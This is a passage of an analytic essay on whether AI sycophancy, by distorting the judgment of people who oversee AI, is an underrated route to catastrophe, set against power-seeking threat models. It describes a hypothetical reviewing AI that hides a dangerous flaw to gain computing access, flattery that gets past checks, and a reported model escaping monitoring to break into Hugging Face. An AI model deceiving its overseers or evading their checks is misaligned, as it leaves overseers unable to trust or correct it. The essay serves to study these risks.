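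*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests why assistants might still prove different. Each conversation involves one person and one AI, so people could end up in countless "dyadic bubbles", each with its own standards for deciding what is true. Members of an online group might at least disagree with each other, but a dyadic bubble has no other person in it to object. This describes delusional spirals well, but those are rare, so the poor record of predictions about filter bubbles is a good reason to doubt that assistants will fragment society. It is a weaker reason to doubt that assistants will lead many people into the same mistake, because those predictions were about people drifting apart.

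Finally, developers have withdrawn flattering models quickly, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. But that update made the model more flattering all at once. If assistants became slightly more flattering every year, users might never complain, although researchers could still check for the change by running the same tests on old and new models. Premise 4 therefore looks false for sudden, crude distortion but plausible for gradual, pleasant distortion.

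### Whether the damage would be permanent

An existential catastrophe has to be permanent, but people have recovered from many periods of bad judgment and from the collapse of whole civilizations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, so a failure in one place can quickly become global, as Covid did. But this shows only that a collapse could spread quickly, not that it would last, and the world recovered from Covid.

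Kulveit and colleagues have a better answer. They argue that even the worst regimes of the past needed people to work, fight and obey, so they eventually failed if they could not meet people's basic needs. A state that gets its revenue and security forces from AI would not depend on people in this way, and could put down a revolt before it began. If that is right, the loss could be permanent, but the reason would be that AI had replaced people's labor. Distorted judgment might have helped cause this, but correcting it afterwards would not be enough to reverse the loss.

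The objection is weak if distortion is only a risk factor, because temporary distortion can still lead to a permanent disaster. In the miss-rate example, the failure the overseers missed in the ninth year would be fatal even if they fully regained their judgment in the eleventh.

### Fast and slow AI progress

Slow erosion could matter less if AI progresses rapidly. Suppose the miss rate starts at 10% and rises by half a percentage point a year, reaching 15% after ten years. If the most dangerous period comes after only two years, the rate is 11%, and distortion has raised the risk by about a tenth instead of a half. Bales also assumes that change will be slow enough for people to follow, at least with the help of AI tools. If AI transformed the world within weeks, the polycrisis he describes would not have time to develop.

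But rapid progress could also crowd the most important decisions into a few years when almost everyone involved uses an assistant. Leaders might have to decide whether to let AI systems design their own successors, and governments might have to decide whether to order a pause. Some kinds of distortion could affect those decisions immediately. An assistant can flatter a chief executive about a plan on the day she proposes it, and two teams can start making the same mistakes as soon as they rely on the same model.

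The same conditions would make good advice unusually valuable. *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* suggests that AI systems with sound judgment might advise against an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever more capable AI, because they recognize that it is too dangerous. A sycophantic assistant would give that warning mainly to leaders who were already worried. If progress is fast, assistants' gradual effect on the public probably matters much less than how candidly they answer a few hundred leaders.

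## Why agent-centered threat models call these effects present-day harms

People who study catastrophic risk from AI have known about sycophancy for years, but they mostly treat it as a present-day harm, like bias or loss of privacy. Kasirzadeh gives an example of how sharply people separate such harms from existential ones. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who had left Google to warn about existential risk, said his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a critic of current AI systems, and that hers were not "existentially serious".

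Much of this separation comes from the threat model that such researchers start with. In an agent-centered threat model, harm comes from an AI system that pursues goals against human interests, and a flattering assistant does not fit that description well.

### What the model requires

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives one of the most careful versions. It makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

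1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems make and carry out plans, and they understand what having power would let them do.
2. Developers have strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use.
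4. Some systems in use do seek power, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance that all six claims are true at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later. The claims reduce to four parts: a capable system, a goal that conflicts with ours, an opportunity and a loss of control.

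| Part | Power-seeking AI | Flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | Needs only to hold a conversation that people like |
| Goal | Plans toward something its developers did not intend | Repeats the kind of answer that raters approved of, without needing a plan |
| Opportunity | Must gain access to money, computers or people who will act for it | Already has it, because users come for advice |
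| Loss of control | Resists people who try to stop it | Does not resist, though its users may not want to stop it |

Current assistants can plan and carry out long tasks, so they have some of the capability in the first row, but flattering people doesn't require it.

The last row matters most to Carlsmith, who contrasts a power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. An AI that does not seek power may also do a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it will not fight people who try to stop it. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it became existential.

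That reasoning relies on people's judgment, which distortion damages. This doesn't refute Carlsmith, because slightly impaired people can still notice a great deal. But it means that the fact that assistants don't resist isn't enough reason to dismiss distortion.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), counts sycophancy as misalignment because its definition includes any harm that comes from the system or its training and that the developer would not endorse, even if the system has no plan. But it places sycophancy among the cases without a long-term goal, which it describes as "easier to identify and address". Its examples of misalignment that could lead to severe harm all involve long-term goals. In one, an AI fabricates polls and hides complaints from the planners to get a city built to its own design.

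On this view, sycophancy is a model defect that better training can remove. Its effects on a whole society would fall mostly under what Shah and colleagues call structural risks, which arise from the interactions of many people, organizations and AI systems. They leave these risks out of the plan, without claiming they are small, because each often needs its own solution and the solutions often require new norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone.

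Distortion also fits awkwardly into that category. Shah and colleagues reserve it for harms that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behavior or one system's alignment. If half a country relies on one flattering assistant, the developer could prevent much of the harm by fixing it.

### Explanations for the classification

One explanation is that the usual definition of catastrophe excludes slow damage. In the passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Toby Ord contrasts a single decisive event with "any combination of events that is bad in sum". That definition would exclude the accumulative pathway, but not distortion as a risk factor for a decisive event. Ord also considers gradual dangers. Kasirzadeh notes that he describes climate change as a slow process to which everyone contributes. So the definition explains only part of the classification, and Kasirzadeh adds that a growing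 number of existential risk researchers do not hold the decisive view.

Kasirzadeh suggests another explanation in a footnote, which is that discussions of existential risk grew up around reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts on its environment and receives rewards for good results. Research on social harms covered other kinds of AI as well. In the simplest version of the agent picture, the person who gives the rewards stands outside the environment and has fixed opinions about what is good, so it is easy to overlook that an agent could change those opinions. The mathematics would also allow a researcher to include the person's beliefs in the environment. The explanation is plausible, but Kasirzadeh does not test it.

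Developers' tests also tend to examine one model at a time. Shah and colleagues describe tests of dangerous capabilities, in which a model attempts tasks that indicate whether it could help someone cause severe harm. They list persuasion as a danger, but as a form of misuse, in which someone deliberately uses an AI to sway voters or deceive a target. A model could pass every such test and still lead two review teams into the same mistake. Developers choose their tests to suit their threat model, so the tests are unlikely to have created the classification of these effects as present-day harms, though they probably help to keep it in place.

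A fourth explanation, that different communities study the two kinds of harm, has the best supporting data. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords to sort them into 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 that mixed the two. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, and that about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the communities.

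The gap may be narrower than that suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had keywords from both fields in their work. The study also doesn't show that the gap caused anyone to misjudge sycophancy, which safety researchers study a great deal. But the gap may explain why fewer people study sycophancy's social effects as a possible cause of catastrophe. The argument that AI flattery could lead to extinction is open to two complaints that Roytburg and Miller describe. Ethics researchers say that unlikely disasters distract from people whom AI is already harming, and safety researchers say that ethics recommendations are often too vague to build into a model.

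The fifth explanation comes from Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, in a commentary on a paper about how humanity might survive powerful AI. She suspects that many people in the debate think too narrowly about how an existential threat can arise, imagining one agent, or several acting together, with central control over something deadly, as a government has over nuclear weapons. She offers the contrasting example of a financial crisis, which no single bank causes. Banks come to depend on each other and gradually lose the ability to absorb losses, until a shock exposes how fragile they have all become.

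Her example also shows why nobody repairs the damage in time. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules, and the system looked sound until reserves were too low to sustain it. Distorted judgment could stay hidden similarly. If an assistant misleads one reviewer and a colleague catches the mistake, the process appears to work, even if the colleague is about to start using the same assistant.

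Vredenburgh adds that the precautionary principle, roughly the rule to avoid actions with a sufficient chance of very serious harm, offers little protection here. Each decision to deploy one more AI system adds very little risk and brings an obvious benefit, so no single decision triggers the rule. The whole series would, but the principle doesn't specify whether to judge decisions individually or together. A company that checks each update for severe harm could therefore approve a hundred slightly more flattering updates in a row.

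This is the most illuminating of the five explanations, though Vredenburgh presents her diagnosis of the field as a conjecture and responds mainly to one paper. It also suggests a way to test oversight, similar to the stress tests that central banks now run to estimate whether banks would survive a sudden shock. Someone could plant the same error in material that several review teams use, then count how many teams catch it.

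### The case for keeping distortion out

Someone who knows all of this could still prefer the agent-centered model because an AI takeover may be irreversible, and it makes sense to prepare first for dangers that can't be corrected. OpenAI restored the older version of GPT-4o within days of noticing the flattery, but people who lose control to a system more capable than they are may never get it back.

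*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that misaligned agents with general intelligence pose catastrophic risks. It also argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly make it easier for people to misuse AI, and that good governance is essential to prevent this. Good governance requires sound collective judgment, so even a defense of the agent-centered view can end up depending on it.

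Few people work on preventing a takeover. Of the 102,329 papers published at the conferences that Roytburg and Miller searched, 2,874 were safety papers, or less than 3%. That count leaves out preprints, but it includes safety research that has little to do with takeover. Flattery has attracted attention from psychiatrists, journalists and regulators, and millions of users can see it for themselves. If every safety researcher who moved to studying flattery left takeover research without being replaced, the move could easily do more harm than good.

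Companies also come under pressure to fix visible harms, because users complain, newspapers report the complaints, and the companies lose customers or face lawsuits. A power-seeking AI, by contrast, might hide its intentions until it was too late for any of this to happen. This argument works well for crude flattery but fails for the kind of damage Vredenburgh describes, which stays invisible because the system keeps compensating for it.

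Finally, a threat model that includes everything gives no guidance. Almost any social problem could make a society worse at handling AI, including inequality, pandemics and bad schools, and an engineer who had to prevent all of them would not know where to start. Even Critch and Russell (2023), who want a broader view, think a classification is worth having only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful action. They note in *TASRA* that sorting AI disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every possible disaster without doing either.

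Distortion passes that test because there are specific measures against it, such as checking whether an assistant's answer changes with the user's opinion and having some reviewers work without the assistant that the others use. But many other risk factors would pass too, so the case for including distortion depends on how large the effect is, which nobody has measured. Until somebody does, leaving it out of a threat model is a defensible choice about priorities, but doing so doesn't show that the effect is harmless.

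### Safety researchers who raised the idea early

In 2018 Wei Dai, an independent researcher, raised the problem with the safety community on an alignment research forum. Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike those they were trained on, and Dai pointed out that human values might fail in the same way. Even an AI that was trying to help could put people in such situations. It might give them power faster than their moral thinking could develop, or offer pleasures much harder to resist than social media. It might also answer a request for a moral argument with one that was extremely persuasive but wrong.

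Dai asked why nobody else seemed to be publicizing this. The researchers who replied mostly agreed that the problem deserved attention. One had a promising approach to another part of alignment and thought he was better placed to work on that. Another said that papers on the topic felt harder to publish, and that people who planned to improve safety incrementally could leave this problem for later. These are only a handful of comments, but they are direct evidence of why some researchers set the idea aside. They seem to have been dividing up the work more than overlooking the problem.

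Dai was still pressing the point seven years later. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), he lists AI manipulation of humans, both intentional and unintentional, among the dangers he has tried to make others understand, and he admits some hopelessness about succeeding. His related essay, *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, offers another explanation of the neglect. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they would be unlikely to release an AI while it remained unsolved. They may not even notice that an illegible problem is unsolved. By this standard, the GPT-4o update made flattery a legible problem, but the possibility that milder flattery makes many overseers wrong at the same time is still mostly illegible.

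In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher on long-term AI risks, wrote about "persuasion tools" such as chatbots, recommendation feeds and programs that help people design propaganda. He expected the tools to improve gradually and defenses to improve too, and forecast a moderate decline in how well societies reason together. He thought even this would make AI's other dangers harder to notice and solve. His argument resembles the one from weaker oversight, although most of his examples involve someone who wants to persuade. He gave a 5% chance that the issue would prove more important than alignment, and doubted that his community could do much about it.

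Kokotajlo's title described this as a takeover by AI without agency. A reader objected that the essay described no takeover in the usual sense and that persuasion tools were better called a risk factor. Kokotajlo agreed that the wording was a mistake. The correction seems right, but it shows how strongly the field associated catastrophe with takeover. He later became best known for AI 2027, a scenario in which misaligned agents are the main danger.

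Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, came closer to describing the mechanism behind sycophancy. She argued that even if nobody intended to build a persuasive system, training AI on naive customer feedback might produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and entrench their misconceptions. Barnes also imagined an assistant so reliable on everyday matters people could check that they came to trust it on matters they couldn't. She gave a 30% chance that such an assistant would be possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, though she called her numbers "very made-up".

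Barnes estimated that persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large a threat as ordinary alignment failure, which could still make it a serious threat. If alignment failure had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, persuasion would add about one percentage point, though some of that would come from deliberate propaganda. She also warned that most potential threats distract from the biggest ones, and that people who had worried about a decline in public reasoning had usually been wrong.

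One of Barnes's recommendations was to avoid training models on naive customer feedback. Four years later, OpenAI used such feedback in the GPT-4o update that it had to withdraw. In a later note on her essay, Barnes, who went on to found METR, was unsure whether to regard persuasion as a separate threat, an example of alignment failure or just one of the ways the world may change. Others have since treated persuasion as part of the agent-centered model. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes it as a power that a hostile AI would have, but adds that people would believe such an AI mostly because trusting it was usually in their interest. People would have the same reason to believe an assistant with no hostile goal.

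Critch and Russell observed that most research on extreme risks had concentrated on one misaligned system, and they instead sorted the risks by who was responsible. Their first category covers harms for which nobody in particular is responsible. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage that time.

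Critch and Russell's comparison with food safety fits distortion even better. No one can detect a trace of lead in a single meal, but small amounts over many meals can slowly damage people's minds, and institutions need people who can think clearly. The remedy was a regulator that tests food for everybody. They argue that AI will similarly need institutions that can observe the interactions among many systems, because auditing each company separately would miss the harm.

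The category of structural risks is still used, but mainly for problems that developers do not plan to solve. Shah and colleagues classify most failures of alignment among many people and many AI systems, a subject of Critch's earlier work, as structural risks. Their plan does not cover structural risks.

### Two AIs that mislead their overseers

Suppose a company's safety team asks an AI to help it review a new model. The team believes the new model is safe, but it has a dangerous flaw. In one case, the reviewing AI hides the flaw because it would gain access to more computers if the new model were released. In the other, it gives the same false reassurance because the team obviously hopes for good news, and agreeable answers scored well in training. The two reports are identical, and the team makes the same mistake in both cases.

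Both cases are misalignment under Shah and colleagues' definition, because the harm in each comes from the AI or its training. But the first belongs with their potentially severe cases, and the second with those that are easier to fix.

The two AIs respond differently when the team tries to protect itself. Suppose the team has a colleague with no known opinion ask the AI to argue that the model is dangerous. The flattering AI will probably report the flaw, because that is what this person seems to want. The power-seeking AI will look for another way to hide it. A defense that works once against flattery will often keep working, but an adversary may defeat a defense as soon as it understands how the defense works.

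But something can adapt to countermeasures without having a motive, as bacteria do when they become resistant to antibiotics. Carlsmith acknowledges that pathogens resemble a power-seeking AI more closely than nuclear contamination does, though they lack its intelligence. Flattery can adapt in much the same way. If the company trains its next AI on the approval of people who use the new check, it will reward any answer that satisfies them, including false answers that get past the check, much as faulty programs got past evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment. This adaptation is slower than an adversary's, and it stops if the company changes how it trains its AI.

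The power-seeking AI is also likely to do more damage per lie, because it can choose when to lie. Suppose each AI misleads the team in five out of 100 reviews, and only one of the 100 concerns a flaw that could be catastrophic. If the flattering AI's errors fall at random, there is a 5% chance that they include that review. The power-seeking AI can choose to lie in that review, so the chance is close to 100%. The real gap is probably smaller, because a flattering AI responds to what the team hopes to hear, and the team may hope hardest for good news about the releases that matter most. The power-seeking AI could also exploit the team's mistake afterward, which the flattering one would not do.

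On these invented numbers, one power-seeking reviewer is as dangerous as 20 flattering ones, even before it exploits the mistake. Flattering assistants exist, but nobody has shown that a power-seeking one is reviewing models today. How the two dangers compare therefore depends on how common each kind of reviewer is, not only on its motive.

The difference in motive justifies different defenses and is a good reason to fear the power-seeking AI more. But both should count as routes to catastrophe, because the flawed model is equally dangerous whichever AI helped it through the review. Sycophancy and power-seeking also make each other harder to detect. A team used to overly cheerful reports from its assistant will probably blame the next one on sycophancy too, even if the AI had another reason to write it.

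## Whether the pathway is underrated

A pathway is underrated here if more effort on it would reduce the risk of catastrophe more than the same effort does in its current use. A flattering AI reviewer and a power-seeking one can both approve the same dangerous model, but that alone doesn't show that people should work more on flattery.

Suppose E people work on a pathway that carries a risk R, and each doubling of their number would remove a share s of that risk. One more person then removes an amount roughly proportional to sR/E. Barnes guessed that persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large a threat as ordinary alignment failure. If the same is true of distortion, and a doubling would remove the same share of the risk in both fields, distortion is underrated when fewer than one person works on it for every ten who work on alignment failure. If a doubling would remove only half as large a share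 for distortion as for alignment failure, the threshold falls to one person for every twenty.

Nobody has reliable values for these quantities. There appear to be no funding totals that separate this work from the rest of AI safety, and no survey in which experts compare the two. Ye and colleagues surveyed experts on sycophancy but did not ask about catastrophe. The best evidence of how much attention the pathway gets is therefore whether companies, governments and scientists have named it in writing as a risk to guard against.

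Others may also be working on a problem that AI safety researchers neglect. Psychiatrists search hospital records for delusions linked to chatbots, journalists report on them, and courts and legislators deal with some of the resulting harm. They mostly respond to severe harm with an identifiable victim. A family can sue over a delusion that led to a death, but nobody can sue because a regulator became slightly too sure of a bad plan. Their work still helps the regulator indirectly, since an assistant that stops flattering vulnerable users will probably flatter officials less too.

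### What the frameworks cover

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The first version, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of dangerous capability (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025. According to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The three remaining categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI handles persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

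The last criterion rules out most of the pathway, because distortion usually builds up slowly and people can often correct it. The criterion makes sense for direct causes of catastrophe, but it also excludes risk factors, however large.

OpenAI also argued that many persuasion problems need society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's case for removing persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". An AI safety researcher told Fortune (2025) anonymously that the decision was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is vaguer than a risk such as help with a chemical attack. The difficulty of testing is a fair point, but it is a weaker reason for also leaving persuasion out of the research categories, since OpenAI created those for risks that it cannot yet measure well.

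OpenAI plans to revise the framework again. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the revision in August, after one of the company's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and another approached OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability. The planned changes concern monitoring, alignment and security, and the announcement does not mention persuasion. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version.

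Manipulation has meanwhile returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal compliance document published in May 2026. It describes how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, presumably because the code does. Its definition covers the "strategic distortion of human behavior", with influence operations and election interference as examples. This definition poorly fits an assistant that flatters users because flattery was rewarded in training, since such an assistant has no strategy.

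OpenAI also treats manipulation in much less detail than the other three risks. It estimates how likely and how severe those three are, and sorts models into tiers for each. For manipulation, it has no tiers and calls its approach "exploratory". Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A million slightly worse decisions would not count as a single incident, however much harm they did in total.

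Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" when the stakes are high. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, still classes harmful manipulation as misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

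Google DeepMind's research goes slightly further than its framework. A study it described in March (Google DeepMind, 2026) randomly assigned people to an explicitly steered model, a less explicitly steered model, or no AI, and measured both the model's propensity to manipulate and its success. Propensity bears on unintended distortion, because a model might manipulate people without anyone asking it to. But the model was steered in both AI groups, so neither shows how an ordinary assistant behaves.

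Anthropic treats the distortion of users' beliefs separately from catastrophic risk. The sections of its *Risk Report* that METR reviewed cover misaligned models and the automation of AI research, while the largest study of unintended distortion in real conversations, which used Anthropic's data, was done as research on users.

Scientific reviews cover unintended distortion more fully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), places manipulation under malicious use and discusses sycophancy in a separate section on human autonomy. That section also gives the argument about oversight, citing researchers who think that weaker decision-making skills could make people worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors, and that such losses could add up across society until they cross a threshold. Bengio and colleagues call these possibilities "highly speculative"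 and add that nobody has methods for measuring them. Kasirzadeh, Douglas and Duvenaud were among the writers, so the group included people who knew the argument. The verdict seems right about the evidence, though the lack of methods is also a reason to develop some.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists the priorities that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries considered most urgent. It includes preventing and measuring sycophancy under mental health and consumer protection. Loss of control is a separate area, where one priority is to verify that AI systems that supervise other AI are trustworthy. A sycophantic assistant used by a safety reviewer belongs in both areas, but the list does not connect them.

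In a wider count published in May 2026, Chalkidis and Søgaard searched documents that seven leading American and Chinese developers released between 2022 and 2025. They found that effects on users' minds received far less attention than hate speech, illegal content, weapons or factual errors. At the leading AI conferences of 2025, only 10 of about 18,000 papers dealt with cognitive and mental health, compared with more than 2,000 on AI safety as a whole. However, Chalkidis and Søgaard looked mainly for skill loss and addiction, and their topics did not include sycophancy, on which Ye and colleagues found 70 papers.

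Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the gap, though they admit the list rests largely on their own impressions. Companies deal first with what the law requires, which fits the return of manipulation at OpenAI. Researchers also prefer problems they can see in a single reply, such as a violent image. A loss of judgment might appear only when someone follows the same person through many conversations.

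Documents about catastrophe mostly cover intentional manipulation, and those about unintended distortion mostly treat it as a harm to individual users. Companies already measure sycophancy and train against it. But almost no one has looked at whether assistants cause the people who oversee AI to be wrong more often, or to make the same mistakes as each other.

### Remedies and what they cost

Neglect of this pathway matters only if working on it would help. Some remedies clearly do help with single answers. Naveed and Fain's instruction to put accuracy first raised a model's accuracy under challenge by 22 percentage points and takes almost no effort to add. A hospital that buys an assistant for its staff has good reason to insist on such an instruction. But users were less satisfied with the accuracy-first chatbot, so a company competing for the general public has a reason to leave the instruction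 out.

Developers could also hide the user's opinion from the model. If a man writes "My new tablets are giving me headaches", software could reword this as "What could be causing these headaches?" and add the fact that he is taking new tablets before the model answers. Yao and colleagues found that a stated opinion was enough to sway every raw model they tested, which suggests that this should help. Rewording takes one extra computing step and most users would never notice it, so developers have little reason to refuse.

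Rewording users' statements as questions would not stop models from backing down when asked "Are you sure?", which is already a question. It would also remove useful evidence when the user has relevant expertise, such as a plumber who suspects the boiler is at fault.

A deeper change would be to train models on what users think of advice later, once they have seen how it turned out. In the earlier example of training on immediate approval, strong optimization (β = 5) raised the share of agreeable answers from 20% to 65%. Suppose that only 45% of raters, instead of 60%, still preferred the agreeable answer a month later. Training on those later ratings would multiply the odds of an agreeable answer by

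(0.45/0.55)^5 ≈ 0.37,

and its share would fall to about 8%.

The 45% is invented, and later ratings would not always be better. The Claude users who regretted acting on a conversation tended to rate it badly, but those who had adopted a false belief did not. So later ratings should help when users find out they were wrong, as when an investment fails. But a user who never learns that his theory of physics is wrong will probably still be grateful that the assistant praised it.

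Waiting to ask users about a chat also has drawbacks. Few will answer questions a month later, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. A company that depends on subscriptions has some incentive to wait anyway, because customers who regret its assistant's advice may leave. A company that earns money from the time people spend with its assistant has less incentive to wait.

Developers can test models over long conversations without affecting users. Kirgis and colleagues found large differences between models in only 20 turns, and a developer that finds a problem this way can fix it quickly. The 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied exchanged an average of about 20,600 messages each with their chatbots. Developers can't simulate conversations that long for every update, but they could run a few hundred turns for a small set of risky situations, and fear of lawsuits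 and bad publicity gives them a reason to.

None of these changes fully solves the problem. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, neither restricting the chatbot to true facts nor making users aware of its flattery eliminated delusional spirals.

Organizations that oversee AI can also protect themselves without waiting for developers. In the earlier example, two review teams that shared an assistant each missed 32% of failures, and about 15% of failures got past both teams. If one team stops using the assistant and its mistakes become independent of the other team's again, the pair will catch more failures than before as long as that team misses fewer than about 47% on its own (0.32 × 0.47 ≈ 0.15). This holds even if the team does worse unaided. Working without the assistant is slower, however, which may be difficult for a small evaluator such as METR.

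Bengio and colleagues mention a cheaper measure, "reliance drills", in which an organization tests whether its staff depend too much on AI. They also describe an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favorable view of AI. Software for safety reviewers could at least make rejecting an assistant's suggestion as easy as accepting it.

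### The case that it is underrated

Someone who holds this view can grant that distortion is a much smaller danger than takeover, because the view is about where one more researcher would be most useful. Hundreds of people have already worked on how to monitor and test a single model, and OpenAI now estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors. That monitoring checks for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. No framework described above assigns anyone to check whether two review teams make the same mistakes because they use the same assistant.

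Researchers usually learn the most from the first studies of a question. The experiment with errors planted in a risk report would take a modest number of people a few weeks. Researchers could turn to other problems with more confidence if the assistant did no harm, and could immediately keep one team independent as a remedy if it did. *AI Epistemic Risks* warns that people's judgment may already be impaired by the time they act, which is a reason to run the experiment soon.

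### The case that it is rated about right or too highly

The argument that the pathway is overrated starts from the experiments in which AI help improved people's everyday decisions and medical novices' diagnoses. If AI help also improves evaluators' judgment, assistants strengthen oversight, and a campaign that made evaluators wary of them would increase the risk.

Companies also have commercial reasons to fix the flattery that users notice, and some alignment work reduces the flattery they don't notice as a by-product. OpenAI, for example, is training its models to be more honest about their own actions and limits. Takeover may be irreversible, and few people can do research on it. Models acting on their own have already caused incidents, while no comparable incident has been traced to a model flattering a safety team. The break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause some of its training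 for two weeks and to keep its largest planned run on hold.

### Where they part

Both sides can accept that assistants flatter people and that oversight matters. They disagree about the strong form of premise 3, that assistants make the people who oversee AI worse judges than they would otherwise be.

The Hugging Face incident shows how hard it is to settle this question from individual cases. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The pathway requires this kind of misjudgment, and it happened at a company whose staff have some of the best AI assistants. But nothing suggests that an assistant contributed to it, and people were underestimating AI long before AI assistants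 existed.

On present evidence, work on flattery as a product defect seems to get roughly the attention it deserves, because users, doctors and courts all push companies to do it. Research on how assistants affect the people who oversee AI is probably underrated. It may be unlikely to reveal serious harm, but hardly anyone is doing it, and a few teams could start without drawing many people away from work on AI takeover.
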